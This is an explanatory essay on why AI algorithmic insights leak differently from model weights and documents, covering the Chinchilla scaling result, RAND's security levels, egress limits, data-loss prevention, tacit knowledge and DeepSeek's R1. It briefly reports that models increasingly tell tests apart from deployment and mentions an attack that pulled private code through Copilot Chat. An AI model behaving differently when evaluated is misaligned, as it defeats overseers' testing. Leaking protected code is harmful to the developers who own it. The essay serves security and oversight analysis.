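# Why algorithmic insights leak differently from model weights and documents

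## What can leak: weights, documents and ideas

An algorithmic insight is a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Companies that develop advanced AI guard these insights, or "ideas" for short, along with two other kinds of secret. Model weights are the numbers, produced by training, that make up the finished model. Documents and code are the written material around the model, from training software and settings files to research notes and slides. Weights, documents and code are all artifacts, which outsiders can get only if someone copies them, photographs them or carries them out. An idea can leak in these ways too, but a person who understands it can also carry it out in their head.

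The difference matters for security because a company can monitor a server more easily than a conversation. It also matters for oversight, because regulators and outside evaluators sometimes ask how a company trains its models, and the company cannot take back what it tells them.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It is built on a neural network, a program that passes text or other data through many layers of simple units. The strengths of the connections between units are called weights, or parameters, and a large model has tens of billions of them or more. An automatic procedure sets the weights during training, adjusting them whenever the network makes a mistake. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*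 (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

Outsiders rarely see everything this work produces, because even the strongest openly released models usually come as weights alone. Apertus, a family of models from a group of Swiss public institutions, is an exception. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a release that includes the weights, data, code and recipes. Apertus is not a frontier model, and its developers acknowledge that fully open models still trail those released only as weights. But a closed company has the same kinds of material on its servers.

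In pretraining, the first stage, developers collect and clean an enormous body of text. The training software runs it through the network token by token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), compares the network's prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), this stage often takes the most computing power. The first Apertus models were pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. By the end, the developer has a "base" set of weights, checkpoints (snapshots of the weights taken during training), and code for cleaning the data and running the chips. The documents include write-ups of what worked, such as the trial comparisons and pretraining retrospective that Xu and colleagues published. A commercial developer would normally keep these to itself. The ideas at this stage concern which text to throw out, how to arrange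 the layers and how large a model the budget justifies.

Post-training turns this text predictor into something people can use. Developers train it further on example answers, problems with checkable solutions, and pairs of better and worse replies. Each step produces a new set of weights. The Apertus team published the weights from each main step, along with the training examples and reply pairs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use, whereas they previously came mostly from larger models and more data. The ideas that developers most want to protect may therefore have shifted toward post-training as well.

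In deployment, the developer puts the final weights on servers, adds a user interface and content filters, and monitors what happens. The ideas used at this stage mostly make the model faster or cheaper to run. One example is quantization, storing the weights at lower numerical precision so they take up less memory.

A model's training recipe is the full set of methods, settings and data choices used to make it. A recipe contains many insights, and someone can learn one without learning the rest.

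### The Chinchilla finding

In 2022 researchers at the AI company DeepMind published an insight about how to balance model size against the amount of training text when compute is fixed. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips can perform in the time available. With a fixed amount, a larger model has to train on less text. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

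The standard advice at the time, from a 2020 analysis by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, was that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested the 2020 advice by training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In some experiments they held the compute fixed and varied the size of the model. The error fell as the model grew, then rose again once the model was so large that it used up the compute before seeing enough text. They estimated the best split between model size and text in three ways, and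 each time found that the two should grow at nearly the same rate. Ten times the compute then means roughly three times as many parameters and three times as many tokens. They concluded that their results differed from the 2020 advice partly because Kaplan's team had used the same training length and learning-rate schedule (the plan for how large each correction to the weights should be) for every model. This made shorter training runs look worse than they needed to.

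Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the rule at scale. Using the same compute budget as Gopher, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size (70 billion parameters), on more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and beat Gopher in 51 of the subjects. They caution that these were their only two comparable runs at large scale.

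The insight now exists in at least four forms. The shortest is a one-sentence rule that the training text should double whenever the model size doubles. Later authors add a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this ratio and the compute formula, which together are enough to calculate the best model size by hand. Substituting 20N for D gives C ≈ 120N², so the best model size is the square root of C/120. For Gopher's compute budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, this gives about 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which almost exactly matches Chinchilla's size and amount of training text.

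The second form is the paper, which gives a reader reasons to believe the sentence. It contains the error curves, the settings for the large run and a formula for the model's error:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the text grows. For a fixed budget, the error is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If the two exponents are about equal, as the experiments suggested, the best ratio D/N is (B/A)^(1/α) for any budget, so a single number can serve as the rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that a ratio of 20 corresponds to B being about 2.85 times A when the exponents are near 0.35.

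Code is the third form. The rule takes two lines, one to compute N and one to compute D. The software that applies it is much longer, because it has to train a network of 70 billion parameters across many chips at once. Hoffmann and colleagues built theirs on two software libraries, JAX and Haiku. A person who knows only the two lines doesn't have that training software.

Chinchilla was trained using a rule about the ratio of training tokens to parameters, but the rule is not written in its weights. Someone with the weights file could count the parameters but would have to look elsewhere for the number of training tokens.

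The finding is also partly out of date. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the analysis, notes that other groups have confirmed that model size and training text should grow together. But many developers no longer use the ratio of 20, because it accounts for the cost of training a model and not the cost of running it afterwards. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, where the Chinchilla rule would have suggested roughly 200 billion, according to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025). A small model trained for longer is cheaper to run, so after enough requests the savings exceed the cost of the extra training, as *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) explains. An insight thus has a shelf life, which ends when rivals find it or something better replaces it.

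### RAND's account of algorithmic insights

The definition of an algorithmic insight at the start of this section comes from RAND, an American nonprofit research organization that had earlier published a framework for protecting model weights. In July 2026 it extended that work to ideas. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, sort insights into three categories that follow the stages of development:

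- Pretraining and training-time insights cover network designs, training procedures, data strategies and findings about scale. The Chinchilla result is one of their examples.
- Post-training insights improve a model after pretraining, usually at low cost. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to steer further training.
- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable in use. They include quantization and also ways of wording a request so that the model works through a problem in steps.

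The definition covers both the concept and its implementation. It excludes weights, raw datasets and computing power, as well as general public knowledge, unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. Under this definition, the published Chinchilla rule no longer counts as something to protect, but a developer's private version that accounts for the cost of running the model could.

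Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat ideas and artifacts as separate things to protect, but they accept that the two overlap. Access to a model's weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A training recipe may exist in code, in an internal document and in its developers' heads at once, so an adversary can steal the code or the document, or get a developer talking. For this reason they decline to match particular safeguards to particular types of insight. They ask instead how large and complex an idea is, how many staff need it, where it is held and whether outsiders could infer it from the product. Small ideas are harder to guard, and they add that some insights fit into a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The Chinchilla rule would fit into any of these. They see no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to defend.

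The evidence behind the report is mostly expert judgment. The main source was a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 with 20 experts, ten of whom attended in person and ten of whom contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and scanned the literature, including documented espionage cases. Participants rated how feasible various methods of theft would be for attackers of different strength, and how well various defenses would work. Most participants came from security, with four experts in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence, meaning the recruitment and manipulation of people. Only one was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety. The panel was therefore better placed to judge how an intruder would get at an idea than to judge which ideas are worth stealing or how soon rivals would find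 them anyway.

The researchers also did not count actual leaks of insights or estimate the damage from any particular theft. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That estimate covers progress across the whole field, much of it published, and does not measure how often secrets leak. The researchers take no position on which insights a company should keep secret and which it should share. Their framework applies once an organization has decided to protect something.

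### Trade secrets and overseers

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Weights, documents and ideas can all qualify, but an idea loses that status when its owner publishes it, as DeepMind did with the Chinchilla rule.

A developer sometimes has to share a secret, or chooses to, without publishing it. It may share it with an overseer, a person outside its management who receives confidential information in order to check the developer's conduct. Regulators, auditors and independent evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities or other faults, can all be overseers. The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act begin on August 2, 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the expert assessment of the same name.

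Many overseers do not need to know how a model was trained. An auditor can check whether a company reported an incident on time without knowing its learning rates. Others ask about training because tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment. An evaluator who knows what the developer rewarded during training has a better idea of where to look for problems. Aggregate figures such as total compute are a poor substitute for this kind of detail. DeepMind used the same amount of compute to train Gopher and Chinchilla, and an overseer who knew only that amount would have had no reason to expect Chinchilla to be much better.

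The same expert assessment observes that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Developers can keep weights private and still allow outside scrutiny by letting evaluators test a model on the developer's own machines without taking a copy. But an evaluator who learns an unpublished successor to the Chinchilla rule will still know it after leaving. Because an idea can't be locked up like a file, developers have to decide whom to tell and in how much detail.

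## How much has to be copied, and what traces copying leaves

Someone who steals a model's weights has to move a very large file, which takes time, disk space and network traffic that the developer can watch for. Copying documents and code leaves fainter traces, and remembering an idea leaves none.

### How long each secret takes to move

In its earlier framework for protecting weights, RAND (2024) estimated that a frontier model takes terabytes to store and reasoned that theft of such large files is easier to monitor or prevent. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, each stored as one byte, would take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it at 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second would take 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

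Speech is much slower. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) estimates that speakers convey about 39 bits a second on average, whatever their language. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. The 17 languages in the study range from 5 bits per syllable (a choice among 32 syllables) to 8 bits (a choice among 256), according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary by CNRS, the French research organization where one of the researchers works. Multiplying each language's figure by its speed in syllables per second gives nearly the same rate.

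Half an hour of talk at that rate comes to 70,200 bits, or just under 9 kilobytes. The weights file is about 110 million times larger and would take some 6,500 years to convey by voice. The speech figure is rough because it measures how unpredictable ordinary speech is, not how much technical detail a listener takes in. At 150 words a minute, a typed transcript of the same half hour would be 4,500 words, or about 27 kilobytes, since plain text uses more bits than it needs. The weights file would still be tens of millions of times larger than the transcript.

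Some secrets lie between these extremes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a custom training pipeline, the software that turns raw data into finished weights, which can need tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 characters a line, 30,000 lines take up 1.2 megabytes. The table compares the three and includes a slow connection of 1 megabit a second to show the effect of a strict limit on outgoing traffic.

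| | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second | Time at the speed of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, a trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days | 6,500 years |
| Code for a training pipeline | 1.2 megabytes | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 68 hours |
| Half an hour of talk | 9 kilobytes | under 0.001 seconds | 0.07 seconds | 30 minutes |

These numbers measure the effort of moving a secret, not its value. A terabyte of random digits takes as long to send as a terabyte of weights but is worth nothing. The Chinchilla rule relating the amount of training text to model size takes about five seconds to say, or some 200 bits, but DeepMind trained more than 400 models to establish it. Such a short message can be valuable because the listener already knows what parameters and tokens are and may have the software and chips to use it.

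### How weights leave

Stealing weights takes four steps: access, staging, transfer and storage. To get access, the thief needs an account or machine that can read the file. RAND advised developers to keep all copies on a few monitored systems and to authorize fewer people to read them. Developers can do this because most people who use a model never need the file. They send requests and get answers through an interface that can block access to the weights.

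Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in May 2025 that it requires two people to authorize access to its weights. It also allows only approved programs to run on employees' computers. Each request for access to the weights leaves a record of who asked and who agreed, and the second person can refuse it.

The number of people with access matters even when each of them is trustworthy. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview with an author of both RAND frameworks, illustrates this with a company that is 98% sure of each of 50 employees. The chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. With five employees, the chance of a leak falls to about 10%. The 98% is Nevo's illustration, not a measurement, and the calculation assumes that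 each person's decision is independent of the others'. But it shows why a developer gains so much by giving fewer people access.

In staging, the thief puts the file somewhere it can be sent out from. The thief may copy it to another machine, split it into parts or encrypt it to disguise the contents. Each step reads a terabyte from storage and usually writes another terabyte elsewhere, which will stand out on a machine that normally handles small files. Storing the weights at lower precision reduces the load, but going from one byte per parameter to half a byte only halves the file.

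The transfer is the most conspicuous step. Anthropic guards against it with egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the computing environments where the weights are kept. If unusual outbound traffic suggests that someone is removing weights, the security systems can block it. Anthropic lists these limits among more than 100 security controls and singles them out as more specific to protecting weights. In 2025 it called them preliminary and said it expected in time to set the limits low enough that an attacker would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed, even after breaking into much of its network. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the aim as protecting weights against non-state attackers.

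A limit on transfer speed does not stop a thief who can copy data slowly over months. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, intruders hid a backdoor in a software update and then chose more than 200 organizations to spy on. Rodriguez and Harris quote Nevo's account that the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access. They copied emails and documents, not model weights, but a thief with 14 months could move a terabyte at an average of only 0.22 megabits a second, less than a quarter of the strict limit in the table. The defender therefore has to add up how much data each destination has received over months, as well as watch for sudden bursts.

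A thief inside the building can also avoid the network by copying the whole file to a portable drive, which would take about 33 minutes at 500 megabytes a second. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a ban on removable drives at the third of their five security levels and searches of people leaving secure workspaces at the fourth.

Once a weights file is on a disk the developer doesn't control, no technical measure can bring it back. In February 2023 Meta released the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. Early in March the weights appeared on a public file-sharing network. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, or 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. A file that size takes about three hours to copy at 100 megabits a second. The people who passed the files on did not need to break into Meta, because Meta had already sent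 out copies. Meta could log each approved download, but it could not limit traffic leaving a university's computers.

RAND cited press coverage of the LLaMA leak, and of one that the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024, as evidence that at least one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly. Neither case shows how well traffic limits work against a thief, because such controls were still new or incomplete a year later, by RAND's count and Anthropic's own description. The LLaMA case does show that controls on weights protect only the copies the developer still holds.

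### How documents and code leave

Documents and code go through the same steps, but staging takes a few seconds and the transfer is too small to notice. Even under the strict limit, the 1.2 megabytes of pipeline code would transfer in ten seconds and look like an email attachment, so a traffic limit designed for terabytes would not stop it.

Written records of algorithmic insights also exist in many more copies than weights do. The 2024 RAND framework calls for developers to keep weights only on servers, never on laptops, from the second security level up. Researchers can't easily work that way with their own code and notes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a fictional company in which a researcher asks a colleague a question about training data. The colleague pastes the full training recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can see, and the researcher downloads it to her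 laptop. Neither has stolen anything, but an attacker who gets into any of those accounts now has the recipe. The company keeps no log and can't tell how many copies exist.

If documents are kept in one central store, the store can log who opened or downloaded each file and when, and an unusual run of downloads can trigger an alert. The log gives investigators names and times to start from, but it does not show whether a person had a good reason for opening or downloading a file.

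Data-loss prevention software monitors the channels through which files could leave, such as email and uploads, and blocks or quarantines material that it recognizes as protected. It may look for labels on files or for passages that match protected material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place this software at the third security level, alongside limits on screen captures and on copying text to unapproved programs. At the fourth level, they add file tainting, in which the operating system marks a sensitive file and everything made from it, including partial copies and exports. The system then refuses to write marked data to an unapproved place unless someone logs an exception.

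With document fingerprinting, the developer gives each person or team a copy with its own hidden marker, so that a copy found outside the company can be traced to whoever received it. The marker can be a small change in the content, such as a slightly altered setting in a training recipe, a version security staff call a canary trap. Fingerprinting doesn't block a transfer, but it may deter an employee who knows about it.

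A person who photographs a screen or copies a page by hand gets around the software but creates an object that investigators may later find. AI coding assistants have added another route. Companies give them access to large parts of their code, and an assistant can reproduce a protected technique in a suggestion to someone who has no permission to open the original file. The repository's log might then record only that the assistant read the file. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat that took source code from private repositories, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

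The RAND security levels are benchmarks, not a survey of what companies do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have the measures at the two lowest levels, which do not include data-loss prevention, tainting or fingerprinting. Anthropic has said less about documents than about weights. It reported that setting up the traffic limits forced it to learn how data flows out of its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to threats. That knowledge should also help protect code, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect weights.

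### How an idea leaves

An employee learns an idea by reading a document, attending a meeting or working on the problem, and the company may have a record of this. Remembering it leaves no record. If the employee later explains the idea to someone over dinner and that person uses it, the first sign may be a rival's model that performs better than expected, though the rival could have found the same method without help.

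Every control on copying misses the middle of this sequence:

- Central storage protects a file from people who lack permission to read it, and the employee had permission.
- A limit on outbound traffic has nothing to measure.
- A download log can show that someone opened a document but not what they remember of it, and many people learn ideas in discussions that no log covers.
- Data-loss prevention software can scan an email but not a conversation in a restaurant, and it can miss a message that puts the idea in new words.
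- A fingerprint in the layout or wording of a document disappears when a person retells the content.

A canary trap based on an altered setting could survive a leak if the employee remembers and repeats the exact number. Someone who recalls only that the ratio was "around 20" accidentally removes the marker. Colleagues who follow the altered recipe get slightly worse results, unless the developer picks a change that makes no difference.

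Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways for an adversary to obtain insights. Most came from the earlier work on weights, but six were specific to insights, and five of those don't involve transferring files: what former employees know, drawing information out of people in conversation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder at a screen. These methods can be enough to steal a diagram or a few lines of code, though not a terabyte of data.

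There is some evidence that sensitive information in offices is easy to read by sight. In a 2016 study that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, testers working with permission tried to do this at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of all attempts took less than 15 minutes. The study covered ordinary office information rather than AI research, so it shows that screens are easy to see, not that a visitor would understand a training recipe. Listening can go undetected for much longer. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the United States embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal containing a listening device, which American intelligence did not find until 1952.

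The best time for a defender to stop an idea from leaking is before a person learns it. After that, the company can only influence where that person goes and whom they talk to. At RAND's highest security level, staff may discuss the most sensitive insights only in approved secure places and may not work on them remotely, and the company may restrict their travel or require them to live on site. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether the benefit of such measures justifies the cost, though they did not generally dispute that the measures are costly or that strong security is needed. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that the more elaborate physical protections, such as soundproofing, were necessary or worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought them essential against a state.

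### Insights between a sentence and a terabyte

Many insights fit neither of the cases contrasted so far, a file too large to hide and an idea too small to detect. Of the properties that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask about, size, access and medium directly affect copying.

Insights vary greatly in size. A new way of wording a prompt takes a few sentences to convey, but 30,000 lines of pipeline code would take the 68 hours given in the table. That figure is for the file as stored. Code repeats itself, so a compressed version might take a quarter of that, or about 17 hours. Even the compressed version is far more than a person could remember exactly, so a thief who wants the working pipeline has to copy it, and the copying passes through systems that keep logs.

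But an engineer who helped build the pipeline may remember how the parts fit together, which approaches failed and which settings mattered, and could write a new version in a different form without remembering the original line by line. The download logs will contain no trace of this, because the engineer copied no files. Rebuilding takes time and skill that a copied file would have saved, so the pipeline's size slows the leak of the whole but doesn't stop its best ideas from leaking.

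Many more people need access to an algorithmic insight than to a model's weights. A company can let thousands of employees use a model while very few can read its weights, but it usually can't let engineers apply a training method without telling them what the method is. RAND noted in 2024 that more people need to know a model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, than need to read its weights, and that the architecture is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". Those people include researchers looking for improvements and engineers making the model run efficiently. Nevo's calculation about 50 trusted employees applies to them too, but there are more of them, and they don't work through a copy-resistant interface. Dividing a recipe among teams can reduce the number of people who know each part.

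When an insight exists in several forms, each needs its own protection. A company can log access to a script and fingerprint a slide, but neither measure covers the people who designed the method. A thief can target the least protected form, so spending heavily on the others may not make the idea much safer.

Some insights leak without any copying because they show in the product. Competitors can see that a chatbot reasons at length before answering and start working on the same approach. A subtle change to the training procedure may leave no visible sign, so it stays secret as long as the people who know it keep quiet. How long an insight stays valuable also matters, since some are valuable for only a few weeks.

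A company can't tell from these properties how much an insight is worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main example is a small and very valuable insight, the attention mechanism of the transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models. Participants in their workshop said an idea like this could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The leak is hypothetical, because Google researchers published the transformer in 2017.

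A company that ranked its secrets by file size would put the weights first, the pipeline code second and the transformer last, even though size doesn't match value. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow that a company can reasonably protect its weights more strongly than its ideas if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. But its most valuable insight may be too small to set off an alarm when someone copies it.

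## What a recipient needs before a leaked idea is useful

A thief can use a stolen model as soon as its weights are on suitable machines, but someone who learns an idea has to build something with it first. Most people who might overhear an idea lack the equipment and skill to do that.

### What each theft gives the thief

Running stolen weights takes no research, but the thief needs staff who can operate the model and chips with enough memory to hold it. The stolen model also falls behind as others improve. By the estimate cited earlier, better methods make a given amount of compute about three times as effective each year, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that leading developers also increase their training compute about fivefold a year. A frontier model trained a year later therefore uses roughly 15 times as much effective compute. The thief can train the stolen model further, but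 is unlikely to close a gap that size without knowing how to build a better model.

A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterward, but it gives the thief nothing to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback. An adversary who had learned the technique before researchers published it in 2017 could have made each later generation of its language models much easier to use.

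A recipient still needs compute, data and engineers to use a leaked idea. One who lacks them could sell the idea to someone better equipped, or use it to fix one weakness in an existing system. Many post-training and deployment methods need so few resources that a small team can apply them to a model whose weights anyone can download. An idea is also more valuable if it carries over easily to other models, tasks or hardware. The Chinchilla rule applies to a wide range of language models, while a method for speeding up computation on one type of chip is little use to a rival with different chips.

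Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that stealing the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would do little for China without the recipe. He expected weights to matter far more once models could do AI research themselves, because a thief could then use the stolen model to find new insights.

### What the laser builders could not learn from papers

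Even a detailed description of a method can leave out the tacit knowledge people need to make it work, which is skill that a person has but has not written down, and often cannot. According to Dennis's 2013 article *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in a CIA journal, the chemist Michael Polanyi developed the concept and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell".

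In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied laboratories trying to build a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure, where electricity tends to jump through the gas as a spark instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defense laboratory first got one working in 1968 but kept it secret until 1970. In 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed their staff and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. The laser suited his study because it was easy to tell whether one worked.

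Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had already been published. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it, but never enough" for others to do it. Scientists could also withhold information from visitors by answering every question truthfully but volunteering nothing.

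Other gaps arose because the builders did not know which details mattered. One design needed electrodes with a particular curve. The laboratory that supplied the design shared the equations for the curve and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. One recipient could not machine the electrodes at all. Another British laboratory filed them roughly to shape from templates, and an American one used lengths of aluminum banister rail, and both versions worked. Collins estimated that telling builders a rough shape was good enough would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, when the equipment for a whole laser cost between £500 and £2,000.

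Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had a working laser. This suggests that a go-between who overhears an AI training method at a party may pass on much less than an engineer who has used it.

Collins chose a new, hands-on field partly because he expected tacit knowledge to be easy to see there, so the result may overstate its importance elsewhere. But he found a similar pattern in a different kind of experiment. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes measurements of sapphire that Russian scientists made 20 years before others managed to repeat them, and Collins again stressed personal contact.

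### What the bomb designers knew

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons if designers stopped working and trained no successors, because the skill is in people as well as documents.

The scientists who built the first atomic bomb expected the design work to be easy once they had the uranium or plutonium. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered about 3,000. The scientists had the basic idea by early 1943, but the staff still had to learn how to shape plutonium, cast explosives without cracks and set them off at almost the same instant.

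By the 1980s American nuclear weapons designers were simulating explosions with computer programs of up to a million lines. They told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still used judgment to decide which parts of the programs to trust, and that a newcomer needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and given up. MacKenzie acknowledges that the designers had a motive to stress experience, because some of them were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests.

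The Soviet bomb project shows how far documents alone can take a recipient. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet team set out to copy it but still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, said the scientists had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Much of the delay came from having to build an atomic industry, not from a lack of tacit knowledge. The description did give the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

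Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory, had full access to Los Alamos documents when it opened in 1952, but its first two bombs fizzled. Its staff had deliberately tried a different design, so missing skill can't fully explain those failures. MacKenzie also notes, as counterevidence, that other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, mostly without much personal contact with an earlier program. Dennis concludes that lacking tacit knowledge makes a program slower and more expensive but probably doesn't stop it, which fits the record better than the claim that documents are useless.

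### Why the best-placed recipients need the leak least

In a 1990 article, the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. A firm's own research therefore helps its staff understand discoveries made elsewhere, in addition to producing new ones.

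Collins's findings on laser laboratories fit this account. The number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. One Canadian expert recognized why a laser worked only because he was experienced enough to notice a property of its transformer that others thought unimportant. AI developers also need more than money. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that large-scale training is a difficult engineering problem, so having many chips does not guarantee a powerful model.

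Absorptive capacity makes the value of a leak harder to judge. A developer close behind the leader can use a leaked idea almost immediately, but it is also the most likely to find the idea without help, so the leak mainly saves it time. A weaker developer might never have found the idea but may be unable to use it. The most damaging leak would go to a developer with plenty of compute and good engineers that had been pursuing the wrong approach.

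### From a one-line idea to a working recipe

A competent team can use some training ideas, such as the Chinchilla rule, as soon as it hears them. "Reward the model for correct answers" is also a short idea, but the team still has to decide which problems to use, how to check the answers and how large each weight update should be.

Bad training settings can make a good idea look wrong. The training schedule was one reason Jared Kaplan's 2020 analysis favored oversized models, and someone who had worked on the Chinchilla study could have warned his team about it in a sentence.

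Someone who learns the Chinchilla rule can skip most of the training runs that went into finding it. Knowing which experiments failed also saves money, but a product doesn't reveal them and a company has little reason to publish them. An engineer who remembers that a promising method failed twice can save a new employer from trying it again, which is one reason hiring is so effective at transferring tacit knowledge.

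The comparison with lasers and bombs is limited because a training script, unlike a working laser, can be sent by email. A stolen script contains its settings, including ones its developers would never have thought to mention. Skills also become standard products over time. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA that once depended on technicians with "golden hands" and is now done by a machine. Public training software and fully open releases such as Apertus are doing something similar for AI. Tacit knowledge therefore probably protects the newest methods best.

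Aschenbrenner thinks secrets are defensible because using them requires detailed knowledge. In *Situational Awareness* he estimates that only dozens of people at a company need the key implementation details of a given breakthrough, even if more must know the basic idea. Restricting those details helps when they are hard to work out, but much less with compact ideas such as the transformer's attention mechanism.

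### How rivals get ideas without a leak

The simplest way to learn about algorithmic insights is to read about them. Until a few years ago, leading developers published most of their methods, including the transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that they had largely stopped.

A rival can also infer an idea from a product. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this observability, and say outsiders may learn something about a model's design from its test scores, answers and response times.

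Researchers working on the same problem may also reach the same answer independently. Collins reports that a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more sophisticated version of the TEA laser, though the simpler version seems not to have occurred to them.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, show how these routes can combine. When OpenAI previewed its first, o1, in September 2024, it said that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on the problems it tries, and that o1 did better with more time to think. OpenAI did not publish the training details and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but rivals knew that the approach worked and roughly which methods to try.

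In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper explaining how it was made. According to the paper, the researchers first rewarded a pretrained model for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, and found that it learned to reason at length without worked examples. For R1, they started with a small set of worked examples. They also reported that scoring each intermediate step and searching systematically through possible solutions had not worked for them. Competitors could now read about the idea, much of the method and some of the failures.

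Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that R1 and its predecessor V3 were competitive with leading American models on several tests, with about a tenth of the compute and budget. The budget comparison needs care because the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run excluded earlier research and experiments. Outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. With that much equipment and experience, DeepSeek was well placed to act on a hint.

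Whether DeepSeek also used OpenAI's models remains in dispute. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and it can transfer abilities without anyone stealing weights or learning the original recipe. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but did not publish that evidence. DeepSeek's researchers later denied deliberately distilling OpenAI's models, but accepted that web pages in their pretraining data contained text written by those models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit part of DeepSeek's success to distillation from reasoning models but do not identify those models. The R1 paper describes using R1's answers to train smaller models, which is separate from OpenAI's allegation.

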